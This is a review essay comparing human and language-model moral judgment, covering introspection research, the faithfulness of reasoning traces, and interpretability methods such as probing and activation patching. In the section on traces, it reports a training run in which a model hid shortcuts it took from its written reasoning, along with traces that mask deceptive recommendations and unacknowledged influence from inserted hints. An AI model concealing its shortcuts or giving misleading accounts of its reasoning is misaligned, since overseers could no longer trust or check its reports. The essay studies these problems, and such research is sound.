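People also give reasons that had no effect on their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another of their studies, students read an excerpt from a novel in which a baby drowns. A passage about the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the excerpt's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read the passage said it had increased the impact.

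Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause such responses, rather than by observing the process behind them. People are therefore right when the real cause is also plausible and noticeable. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose many of the situations because they expected people to be wrong, so these studies show that such errors happen but not how common they are.

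Newer evidence is more favorable to human self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between movies, that differed in nine features. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The average correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from their choices was .80 and .86 in the two studies of homes and .57 in the study of movies. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices were less accurate about that participant's weights, which suggests that people know something about their own process that they couldn't infer from their choices. However, none of these choices were moral, and a list of features makes the real causes easy to notice.

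For moral judgment, the best-known evidence is what the psychologist Jonathan Haidt called moral dumbfounding, in which people insist that something is wrong, such as sex between a brother and sister, but can't say why. Haidt concluded that moral judgments mostly come from intuition and that people reason afterward to justify them. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) points out a gap in this argument. If someone's principle is simply that siblings shouldn't have sex, they know the principle and have already stated it, even if they can't defend it.

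They therefore first checked which principles people's judgments followed. In one pair of stories, a man pulls a lever that drops someone in front of a runaway boxcar to slow it and save five people. In the other, the lever diverts the boxcar to save the five, but also drops someone onto the side track. People rated the first action as less permissible, in line with the principle that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect. The ratings of 332 people differed in the predicted direction for all 18 such pairs, and significantly for all but one. Participants then saw pairs whose two stories they had judged differently and explained why.

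| Principle | Gave a sufficient justification | Unsure how to justify it | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is worse than omission | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm by physical contact is worse | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Harm as a means is worse than as a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |

A justification was sufficient if it named a difference between the stories that could explain the person's ratings. People could usually do this for actions and omissions but not for means and side effects. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues later studied the distinction between means and side effects in a large web sample, in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007). The 81% doesn't prove that people consciously used the principle about actions, because they could have worked it out only when asked. As Cushman and colleagues say, their method is better at ruling out conscious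 reasoning than at confirming it.

### Which reasons models give

Researchers compare reasons by listing the possible ones and marking which appear in each text. The list matters because readers easily overlook what is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who read models' moral reasoning detected omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts, and their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they detected errors.

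*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to universal principles. A language model assigned a stage to more than 600 answers that 13 models gave to six classic dilemmas. It put 86% of the answers in the top two stages, where the paper places only about 20% of people. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it.

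The human figures are the weakest part of this comparison. They are round estimates, and one source the paper cites for them, the Moral Machine experiment, recorded choices about driverless cars, not stages of justification. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that the highest stages resemble what developers reward in training. A judge model trained the same way may be quick to take such language for maturity.

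Their other main finding is that justifications and actions sometimes don't match. The two were clearly associated overall (Cramér's *V* was .61), but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage justifications for actions that the paper considers more typical of stages 3 and 4. This is hard to interpret because an action doesn't have a stage of its own. In Kohlberg's most famous dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that his dying wife needs, and someone at any stage could argue for either choice. A better test of whether a justification fits a choice would be to change the facts the justification relies on, as with Dana's intention.

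*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) examines how reasons change within a trace. GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B each reasoned through 1,200 scenarios, taking four steps per scenario. For each step, a scoring model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The highest-scoring theory changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16% to 18% of traces.

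These figures probably overstate how much the reasoning changes. The leading theory often got only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift in emphasis could count as a switch. The prompt also told models to evaluate the situation "from multiple perspectives" in the third step, where all three became more utilitarian. The models were far from random, since a leading theory picked at random at each step would change 80% of the time and stay the same throughout in under 1% of traces. The study didn't give people the same four steps, so it can't show whether human reasoning moves between theories as often. Its "faithfulness" score measures whether each switch between theories is justified.

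### Reasons given before and after the choice

People in Cushman and colleagues' study explained judgments they had already made. The closest equivalent in a model is an explanation written after the answer, while a trace written before it is more like thinking aloud. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) show in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* that the order matters. They gave a range of models 640 dilemmas about whom a driverless car should save and asked for reasons either before or after the choice. Another model then sorted the reasons into eight consequentialist types, such as saving the most lives, and eight deontological types, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable.

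| | Reasons first | Choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share minus deontological share | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Average score for saving the larger group (maximum 1) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The paper's claim that reasoning before the choice tends to favor deontological principles is true only in comparison with reasoning after the choice. The figure of 0.05 means that about 53% of the reasons given before the choice were consequentialist, against 62% after it. Models trained to reason don't fit the claim well either. In five of six pairs, their traces were more consequentialist than the step-by-step reasoning of a similar ordinary model.

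The models made different choices in the two conditions, which could explain why their reasons differed, so the reasons given after a choice aren't necessarily rationalizations. Saving one doctor instead of five criminals can't be justified as saving the most lives, but it can be justified by the doctor's future contribution, which is also a consequentialist reason. Comparing only the runs that ended in the same choice would separate the effect of giving reasons before or after choosing from the effect of the choice itself.

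### Whether the stated reasons moved the answer

Samway and colleagues also found that reasons given before the choice generally predicted how often models saved the larger group better than reasons given afterward. This is encouraging for the use of traces as evidence, but the correlations compare whole models. Models that often cite the number of lives tend to save more lives, which doesn't show that citing it changed any particular choice. Samway and colleagues say they can't establish causality.

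Morris and colleagues' method would be a more direct test. A researcher could estimate each feature's weight from a conjoint study of the model's answers and compare it with the weight the model reports. A second model could play the role of the observers in their method, estimating the weights from the first model's answers alone. If its estimates were as accurate as the first model's reports, those reports would be no evidence that the first model has special access to its own process.

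Existing studies give several reasons to doubt written reasoning as evidence. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five model families with and without extended reasoning, and the verdict changed in only 1% to 9% of scenarios. In all five families, the ethical theory that a model gave as the basis for its verdict changed more often than the verdict itself (for GPT-5.5, 11% compared with 6%). So in most of these scenarios the models could reach the same verdict without the extra text, although they might have weighed the same considerations internally.

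A reasoning trace can also fit either answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same factual question under different conditions. The step-by-step reasoning remained very similar, and only GPT-4o's reasoning reliably changed with its answer.

A model can check its reasoning in writing and still give inconsistent verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked about the same moral conflicts in three formats. When the reasoning traces showed the model checking its reasoning in all three, the verdicts agreed 38% of the time, compared with 76% when the traces showed no checking. This doesn't show that checking makes verdicts less consistent, because hard cases may well cause both the checking and the disagreement.

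Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, tested whether a model's decision can be predicted from the reasoning trace that precedes it. In one of their dilemmas, a manager praises you for a colleague's work, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise. They cut off each of Gemma 3 27B's traces just before it revealed the choice and had another model predict that choice. The predictions were right about 97% of the time when Gemma went on to recommend honesty and 53% of the time when it recommended deception.

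The paper describes 53% as no better than chance, but random guessing would also have correctly identified only about half of the honest traces. In a sample with equal numbers of honest and deceptive traces, these rates mean that a guess of "deceptive" was right about 95% of the time and a guess of "honest" about 67%. The traces do contain information about the decision, but nearly half of those that led to deception looked as if they would lead to honesty, often because they read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

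Yuan and colleagues also found that models recommended honesty more often when they reasoned first, whereas earlier experiments suggest that people become less honest when they have time to deliberate. This is evidence against a process match, though the models were choosing what to recommend and did not stand to lose a raise themselves.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that when a training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

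### Whether the text took part in the answer

Replacing the trace is the simplest test. Experts wrote arguments of about 500 words for both options in 30 dilemmas from *MoReBench* (2025), and researchers inserted them into three models in place of the models' own traces. The models changed their choice in 81% to 92% of cases when the argument supported the option they had rejected, and in 1% to 10% when it supported the option they had chosen.

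The paper goes too far in concluding that models' reasoning is probably faithful in this setting. The experiment shows that the text in a trace *can* determine the choice. It doesn't show that the traces models write themselves accurately describe the causes of their choices, and Dana's case would pass the same test. It also doesn't show which part of the text had the effect, because a model could ignore the argument and copy its conclusion.

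*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tests question answering with controls that would help here: keeping only the last line of a trace, removing that line, keeping a random half of the steps, inserting an unrelated trace, or leaving the trace empty. *Why2Speak* (2026) shows why such controls matter. Disrupting the format of a trace was enough to change a model's behavior, so the raw number of changed decisions greatly overstated the effect of the reasoning. A modest but reliable effect remained after comparison with neutral filler text. For example, if deleting the reasoning changes 30% of answers and replacing it with filler changes 22%, only 8 percentage points are clearly due to the content of the reasoning.

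Hand edits can also produce text the model would never write. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) recommends resampling instead. The researcher goes back to a sentence, has the model continue from there many times, and compares the answers from continuations that include the sentence's content with the answers from those that don't. Because the model may make the same point later, the second group must contain only continuations that never make it. In decision-making tasks, hand edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. In the Dana example, the researcher would resample from the sentence about intention and see whether the verdict changes when the trace never mentions intention.

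Traces matter most when a problem takes many dependent steps. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it writes the next token, but it can write down an intermediate result and build on it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut traces at the point where the model seemed to have settled on an answer. The text after that point was mostly padding on tasks with simple answers, but on tasks that needed more computation, cutting it could remove useful work.

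Even then, the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that 31.6% of correct answers to the hardest math problems came with invalid reasoning. Models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems still solved 82% of problems of a familiar kind, though they never wrote a valid trace. A model can reason well internally and write its reasoning down badly, so the paper doesn't conclude that traces are useless.

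*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier tests and reports that faithfulness depends on the model and the task. Most moral vignettes are short and need few steps, so the model may not need most of its trace to reach an answer. A better test case would be one where five people each caused part of some damage and the model has to divide the cost. If the model works out each share in its trace, the researcher can change one of the figures halfway through and check whether the final division changes to match.

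### Whether shared unfaithfulness is a similarity

People and models may seem alike in misreporting the causes of their judgments, and the parallel can be close. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that hints inserted into models' reasoning traces changed their answers, and that the models didn't acknowledge the hints' influence. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly denied that an item's position had influenced their choices.

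If Haidt is right that people mostly judge by intuition and find reasons afterward, then a model could judge as people do even when its explanations miss the real causes of its answers. But shared unfaithfulness is weak evidence that the processes match, because explanations can be wrong in countless ways. Models also learn from the explanations people write, so they could give the same plausible but wrong reasons whatever process produced their answers.

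Comparing which causes people and models fail to report would be more informative. Cushman and colleagues' three principles could be used to test this. A researcher would first check that the model's judgments differ between the stories in each pair as people's do, then ask it to explain the difference and score its explanations by the same rules used for people's. A model that has learned from philosophy texts could probably explain the distinction between means and side effects nearly every time, whereas people did so in only 32% of their justifications. Its explanations might then be more accurate than people's, but that would still be a difference between the model and people.

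## Looking inside the model with probes and interventions

A model's written reasons for an answer can differ from what caused it, so researchers also examine the model's hidden states directly. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, they can record every hidden state, change it and run the model again. The methods below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
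|---|---|---|
| Probe: predict a property from hidden states | The hidden states contain information about the property | Whether the model uses it |
| Geometry: compare distances between hidden states with human ratings | The model's states group cases as people do | Why they do, and whether the grouping affects answers |
| Ablation: remove a part's output | The answer depends on that part | Whether the part does anything specific to morality |
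| Steering: add a pattern of activity | The pattern can move the answer | Whether the model normally reaches answers that way |
| Activation patching: copy activity from one run into another | The part carries a difference between the runs that affects the answer | Which difference it carries |

### Reading a property with a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that the chairman's side effect is bad. She records the model's hidden state at the last token of 400 similar stories, half with bad effects and half with good ones, and trains a linear probe on 300 of them. The probe learns a weight for each number in the hidden state and labels a story "bad" if the weighted sum is above a threshold. If it labels 95 of the other 100 stories correctly, the hidden states contain information about badness, or about something that correlated with badness in these stories.

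A probe trained on Knobe's wording about harming and helping the environment could be detecting the word "harm" rather than badness. The disease and parasite stories can separate the two. The probe has learned the verb if it labels "help a disease spread" as good, and something closer to badness if it labels the story as bad.

A probe may also succeed by learning the task itself. Davies and Khakzar (2024) explain in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can do this regardless of what the model represents. Simple linear probes reduce this risk, but they miss anything the model encodes nonlinearly, so their failure doesn't show that the information is absent.

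Even an accurate probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, *b* for how bad the effect is and *m* for how much money is at stake, and the later layers compute the score for "yes" as 3*b* + 0*m*. A probe can read *m* perfectly, even though changing *m* never changes the answer.

The same caution applies to labels on individual neurons, the small units inside a layer. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a platform on which an AI describes what each neuron responds to. In every group of moral prompts, about 5% of the neurons it listed had ethics-related descriptions. When the listed neurons were ranked by activity, the highest-ranked ethics-labeled neuron was typically third for trolley problems and ninth for the other groups. They point out that a high rank doesn't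 show that a neuron influences the verdict, and that a small share of ethics-labeled neurons doesn't show that ethics matters little.

### Comparing the model's geometry with human ratings

Researchers can also use representational similarity analysis to test whether a model's hidden states are arranged like people's judgments. They measure the distance between the hidden states for each pair of cases, ask people to rate how different the two cases are, and correlate the distances with the ratings.

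| Pair (invented numbers) | People's rated difference | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and fraud | 1 | 10 |
| Fraud and rudeness | 3 | 30 |
| Theft and rudeness | 4 | 35 |

The correlation here is .99, although the two columns use different units and nobody has matched parts of the network to parts of a person. The method is convenient because it doesn't require such a match, but this also limits what the result can show. Theft and fraud both involve money, so a model that sorted texts by topic would produce the same pattern. The researcher could test for this by adding cases that share a topic but differ in moral status, such as borrowing a bicycle and stealing one.

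Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used a related method on 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used moral foundations theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they averaged the hidden states for about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting ones. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that points from the contrasting scenarios toward the scenarios for that foundation. They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation and measured how far each post's hidden state lay along each direction. They used violations of mere social norms as a control.

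In all seven base models (the versions trained only to predict text), posts labeled with each of the five foundations scored higher on average on that foundation's direction than the social-norm baseline did. The gaps ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, even the largest gap would mean that a labeled post outscored a baseline post only about 69% of the time. The team also picked the layer with the greatest separation in each case, which favors larger gaps. The models clearly represent something related to people's labels, but the paper's claim that their moral concepts are "isomorphic to human judgment" is much too strong.

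Yu and colleagues also take the separate directions as support for moral pluralism, the view that morality has several distinct dimensions, against the view that morality is entirely a matter of perceived harm. But they built one direction for each foundation, and the same procedure would probably produce separate directions for five kinds of harm. A stronger test would be to remove a harm direction from the hidden states and check whether the model still rates harmless violations of sanctity as wrong.

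The evidence from people has a similar limit. Yu and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which different moral concerns activate overlapping areas but produce distinguishable finer patterns of activity. Identifying the concerns from these patterns is a form of probing, so it doesn't show that the brain uses the differences to reach a verdict.

### Adding and removing activity

Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses the information. Yu and colleagues added each foundation's direction to the hidden states while the model answered a standard questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding more of the direction steadily raised the model's scores on that foundation, and subtracting it lowered them. The directions can affect the models' answers, but a direction made from texts about care might strengthen everything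 associated with caring, including vocabulary that the questionnaire also uses.

The result of an intervention also depends on what counts as a changed answer. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) edited the path between parts of three small models to make them reason in a more utilitarian or a more duty-based way. They measured success by checking whether the output named utilitarianism or deontology, or which of the two words was more likely after "From a". An edit could pass either check by changing the label a model puts on its reasoning without changing its verdict.

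In ablation, researchers replace the output of one part of a model with zeros or with its average, and measure how much of an effect disappears. They have to compare this drop with the drop from ablating random parts of the same size, because almost any damage to a network can weaken its answers.

### Activation patching on one minimal pair

Patching is more specific than ablation because it tests whether a part of the model carries the difference between two particular prompts. The parts are often attention heads, which sit inside each layer and bring information from earlier tokens into a later token's hidden state. The prompts "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", from *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026), illustrate the method. The numbers below are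 invented.

1. Run the "Comforting" prompt and save the output of every attention head at every token.
2. Score the model's next word by adding up the probabilities of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "right", and subtracting those of 14 negative words. Suppose the score is 0.50.
3. Run the "Mocking" prompt and score it in the same way. Suppose the score is −0.30, so the gap between the prompts is 0.80.
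4. Run "Mocking" again, but replace one head's output with the output saved from "Comforting". Let the rest of the model continue from there.
5. Compare the scores. If the new score is −0.14, the head has an effect of 0.16, or a fifth of the gap.
6. Repeat this for every head, one at a time, restoring the others each time.

The two versions must have the same number of tokens so that the saved outputs fit into the same positions. The effects of single heads don't have to add up to 0.80, because heads can duplicate or counteract one another.

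In this example, the head passes on something that differs between comforting and mocking and affects the answer. From one pair, we can't tell whether it is the moral status of the act, its general pleasantness, or the fact that one verb is much nastier than the other.

### The side-effect asymmetry before and after fine-tuning

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* patches activity between the base and fine-tuned versions of a model instead of between two prompts. The bias in its title is Knobe's side-effect asymmetry. The models rated how intentional the effects were in 80 stories, on a scale from 0 to 10. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The researchers then fed each story to both versions of a model and, at one layer, replaced the fine-tuned version's hidden states with the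 base version's.

| Model | Asymmetry before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with the most effective patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

The asymmetry is the average rating for bad effects minus the average for good ones. It was 3.15 in a human study with only 22 participants and 20 of the stories. In the larger Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuning raised it from 0.39 to 6.07, almost twice the human figure.

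The paper's conclusion that the asymmetry is localized in a small set of layers doesn't follow from the finding that patching just one of them removes it. Replacing all the hidden states at layer 11 discards everything the fine-tuned model did in layers 1 to 11, so the patched system is the base model up to that point and the fine-tuned model afterward. If the patch comes late enough, the system has to give nearly the base model's answers, which barely show the asymmetry. An early patch that removes the asymmetry is more informative, because it shows that the later fine-tuned layers can't produce it from the base model's states. They must also need changes that fine-tuning made to earlier layers, though not necessarily to the patched layer.

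The paper's check for side effects also suggests that the patch undid much of the fine-tuning, not just the asymmetry. The paper reports that patching hardly changed average performance on four standard tests, but for Mistral this was because large changes canceled out. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell from 56% to 46%, and its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU rose from 53% to 59%. Both moved toward the base model's scores of 43% and 59%.

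The study still supports the behavioral finding that fine-tuning strengthens the asymmetry. To learn how the fine-tuned model produces it, a researcher could patch individual attention heads between the chairman's harm and help stories. She could then use the disease and parasite stories to check whether the heads she finds respond to how bad the effect is or to word associations.

### Whether the parts behind moral answers are moral

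Liga and colleagues applied the same kind of reasoning to moral judgment in general. A part of a model that affects how it completes "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" might respond to moral content, to any judgment by a standard, or to the word "morally". They tested these possibilities on 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, half base models and half fine-tuned to follow instructions.

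They first located the ten attention heads in each model that most distinguished an earlier set of moral pairs from neutral ones. They then wrote new pairs to test those heads. Five annotators who didn't know the study's hypotheses rated 242 of the pairs, and 227 were kept based on their ratings.

| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
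| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party |
| Taste | 24 | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after steady rain or after severe drought |

The annotators rated how much each issue was a moral one on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the four other kinds of norm averaged 0.2. Each pair appeared in prompts ending in "is morally" and in prompts ending in "is".

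The main measure is a head's share, which is the size of its effect on a pair divided by the sum of the sizes of all heads' effects on that pair. In the invented example, if the sizes of all the heads' effects added up to 1.60, the head with an effect of 0.16 would have a share of 10%. The next table gives the study's main comparisons and the conclusion one might draw from each alone. Confidence intervals are in parentheses.

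| Comparison | Result | Tempting conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Raw effects, moral against neutral pairs | Significantly different for 442 of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2 1B | Most heads are moral |
| Shares, moral against neutral pairs | The ten heads' share is 1.3 to 2.1 times as large on moral pairs in 13 of 14 models | These ten heads are moral |
| Shares, moral against other norms, with "morally" | Ratio of 1.00 (0.92 to 1.07) | The heads serve every kind of norm |
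| Shares, moral against other norms, without "morally" | Ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) | The word wasn't hiding a preference for moral content |
| Shares, other norms against things, without "morally" | Ratio of 1.21 (1.14 to 1.28) | The heads favor judgments of conduct |
| Shares, other norms against events that befall a person, without "morally" | Ratio of 1.00 (0.92 to 1.09) | The heads favor whatever is good or bad for a person |

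Dividing by the total matters because nearly every head had larger effects on the moral pairs. The neutral pairs in the early comparison also had different endings, such as "is typically", and different answer words. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average effect of a head was 2.25 times as large on moral pairs as on these neutral pairs. The ratio was only 1.03 when the comparison pairs were about other norms and had the same ending and answer words as the moral pairs.

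The last row comes from 58 extra pairs, such as winning or losing a raffle, in which something happens to a person but nobody's conduct is judged. Without these pairs, the results would have suggested that the heads specialize in judging what people do. With "morally" in the prompt, the pairs fell about halfway between the other norms and the things, so whether conduct is being judged may still matter a little with that wording. Three language models checked the 58 pairs in place of the human annotators.

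Choosing heads for their effects on moral pairs can also make them look more specialized for morality than they are. Liga and colleagues therefore picked ten new heads using half of the moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads' share was 1.04 times as large on moral pairs as on other norms. For heads chosen on the other norms, the ratio in favor of those norms was similar, at 1.01. The original ten heads were also selected on moral material, which could have inflated their ratio, so their ratio of 1.00 is more convincing evidence against specialization.

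### How much the models need these heads

When the prompt included "morally", replacing the ten heads' outputs with their averages removed a median of 23% of the preference for the better version of a moral pair and 28% for pairs about other norms. Without the word, the losses were 18% and 21%.

The team also tried 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing set of moral test questions. One acceptable example describes training an enormous dog to shake hands, and an unacceptable one describes smothering a baby. Removing the located heads reduced the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by a median of 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. This shows that the heads matter for sentences the researchers didn't write. The experiment doesn't test whether the heads are specifically moral, because ETHICS has no matching scenarios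 about tents or hedges.

The result is weaker when a model has to choose between two actions labeled "A" and "B". In this format, only six models for moral pairs and seven for other norms did worse after losing the located heads than after losing any of the random sets. Many human experiments use this kind of choice, so the heads that matter for completing a sentence with "wrong" may not be the ones that matter for answering a vignette.

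Even on the sentence completions, about three-quarters of the preference remained after the ten heads were removed, so a part of the model that is specific to morality could in principle lie elsewhere. Liga and colleagues looked for one and found only small effects. For instance, they identified neurons that distinguished moral pairs from pairs about other norms and replaced those neurons' outputs with averages. In four Llama models, this reduced the preference on moral pairs by 5% to 9% and barely affected the other pairs, but only when the word "morally" was absent.

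The team tested whether these neurons responded to morality or just to the situations in the moral pairs by writing "twins" that differed only in who bears the consequence, such as driving off without fastening your child's seat belt versus your own. Removing the neurons weakened the model's judgment of both twins about equally, so the neurons seem to respond to the kind of situation more than to its moral status.

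### Features that detect "morally" and information that does little

Liga and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned set. Researchers like features because many seem to represent a recognizable concept. A feature that is active on moral prompts and inactive on neutral ones is easy to call a moral feature.

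Most of the features that passed this test were detecting the word "morally". On descriptive phrases such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", their activity reached 70% to 99% of its level on moral phrases that included the word. On moral phrases without the word, it was 1% to 33% of that level. Comparing only moral prompts ending in "morally" with neutral prompts ending in something else would not have revealed this. The features also captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so they are less informative than the heads about how the models judge.

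The models represent which standard applies, such as morality or manners. When prompted to complete "is a matter of", they favored the annotators' chosen standard in 81% to 92% of cases. A probe could also identify the standard from the located heads' output with 83% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. But a probe on ten random heads was also 83% accurate, and the located heads contributed equally to moral and other judgments.

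This information does have some effect. When the team removed a direction associated with moral words from the hidden states of the eight smallest models, the preference on moral pairs fell by 2% to 11%. In seven of the eight, it fell by more than the preference on other pairs. By contrast, a direction that separates acceptable from unacceptable acts strongly shifted moral judgments in all 14 models, even though it was computed only from pairs about other norms. A probe could read both kinds of information, so only the interventions showed how much their effects differ.

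### What disrupting a human brain shows

For people, the closest equivalent of ablation is transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly disrupts activity in the brain tissue beneath it. Brain imaging can show that an area is active during moral judgment, but Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015) note in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction* that it cannot show that this activity affects the judgment.

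Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, stimulated an area above and behind the right ear that is involved in reasoning about other people's mental states. They did this before people made moral judgments in one experiment and during the judgments in another. Both times, people relied less on what the actor believed or intended. The effect was especially clear for attempted harms, which people judged more permissible. If someone puts sugar in a friend's coffee believing it is poison, for example, giving less weight to the belief gives relatively more weight to the harmless outcome.

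Later researchers agree that the right temporo-parietal junction matters but disagree on how. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, report that stimulation mainly affects judgments of attempted harm in some studies and of accidental harm in others. They suggest that the area may contribute to moral judgment in more than one way, and that different study designs reveal different contributions. In research on charitable giving, Obeso, Moisa and colleagues (2018), in *A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict*, tried to distinguish three possible roles for the area: motivating people to help, signaling a conflict between moral and material values, and representing concern for reputation.

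Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues (2014), in *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ*, compared the temporoparietal junction with part of the right prefrontal cortex. A later review, *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, reports that disrupting the prefrontal site made people less utilitarian in dilemmas involving personal harm, while disrupting the junction had the same effect in impersonal dilemmas. The human evidence therefore includes causal effects of particular brain areas, but researchers don't yet agree on what each area does.

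### Whether people have separate moral machinery

Psychologists also disagree about whether moral judgment is a separate domain of the mind. Elliot Turiel argued that people distinguish moral rules from conventions by how serious a violation is, how widely the rule applies and whether the rule depends on authority. A child may say that a teacher's permission would make it fine to wear pajamas to school but not to hit someone. Haidt, and separately the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, instead treated moral judgment as one use of a broader capacity for evaluating conduct.

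Liga and colleagues' models use mostly the same machinery for different norms, which looks more like the second view. The researchers rightly take no position on which view is true of people. The models resemble us in this respect only if human moral judgment also uses general machinery, and that hasn't been settled.

The findings may also show that the dispute contains two questions, whether someone can tell moral matters from matters of manners and whether a separate system produces moral verdicts. The models can tell the two kinds of matter apart while using the same heads to judge both. People could likewise draw all of Turiel's distinctions without a separate system for moral verdicts. Young and colleagues' result fits this possibility, since the area they disrupted is involved in reasoning about mental states, which people also do in nonmoral situations.

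### What a mechanism match would require

Humans and a language model share a mechanism only if they have corresponding parts and disrupting those parts has corresponding effects. Young and colleagues' finding suggests a way to test this. A researcher would write stories that independently vary whether someone intends harm and whether harm results, then look for parts of the model whose removal reduces the effect of intention on how often the model calls the act wrong, without reducing the effect of the outcome.

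| Story | Intact model | Only intention counts for less | Everything counts for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bad intention, no harm | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Accidental harm | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Attempted harm | 70% | 40% | 45% |
| Deliberate harm | 90% | 60% | 55% |

Both damaged versions rate attempted harm as much less wrong, so a researcher who tested only that story could mistake general damage for a match with the human result. The two versions differ on accidents, where the outcome still adds 20 points in the third column but only 10 in the last.

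Passing this test would be a good start, but a mechanism match also depends on how the parts work together. The part that supplies information about intention should receive it from parts that infer what the actor believed, and pass it to parts that combine it with the outcome. Researchers would have to show that these connections exist in both people and the model, and check them on stories they hadn't used to find the parts.

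The comparison also needs the right level of detail, and a workable one is the functional part, such as whatever makes intention count toward the verdict. In the brain this could be one area or a network of areas, and in the model it could be a dozen attention heads or a direction in the hidden states. Saying only that some part affects the verdict is too broad, because that is true of any system that reads a story and answers. Matching single heads to single brain cells is too detailed, because brain stimulation affects a patch of tissue with vast numbers of cells, and nothing suggests that heads and cells divide up the work in the same way.

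At that level of detail, internal evidence may support the claim that humans and models share a process before it supports the claim that they share a mechanism. Ku and colleagues assign probing and patching to Marr's implementation level, but Davies and Khakzar argue that such methods can reveal representations and algorithms, which belong to his middle level. Both can be right, depending on how the methods are used. Finding that a model represents blame and needs that representation to call an effect intentional would support the blame account of the model's process, even if nobody knew which brain area played the same role in people.

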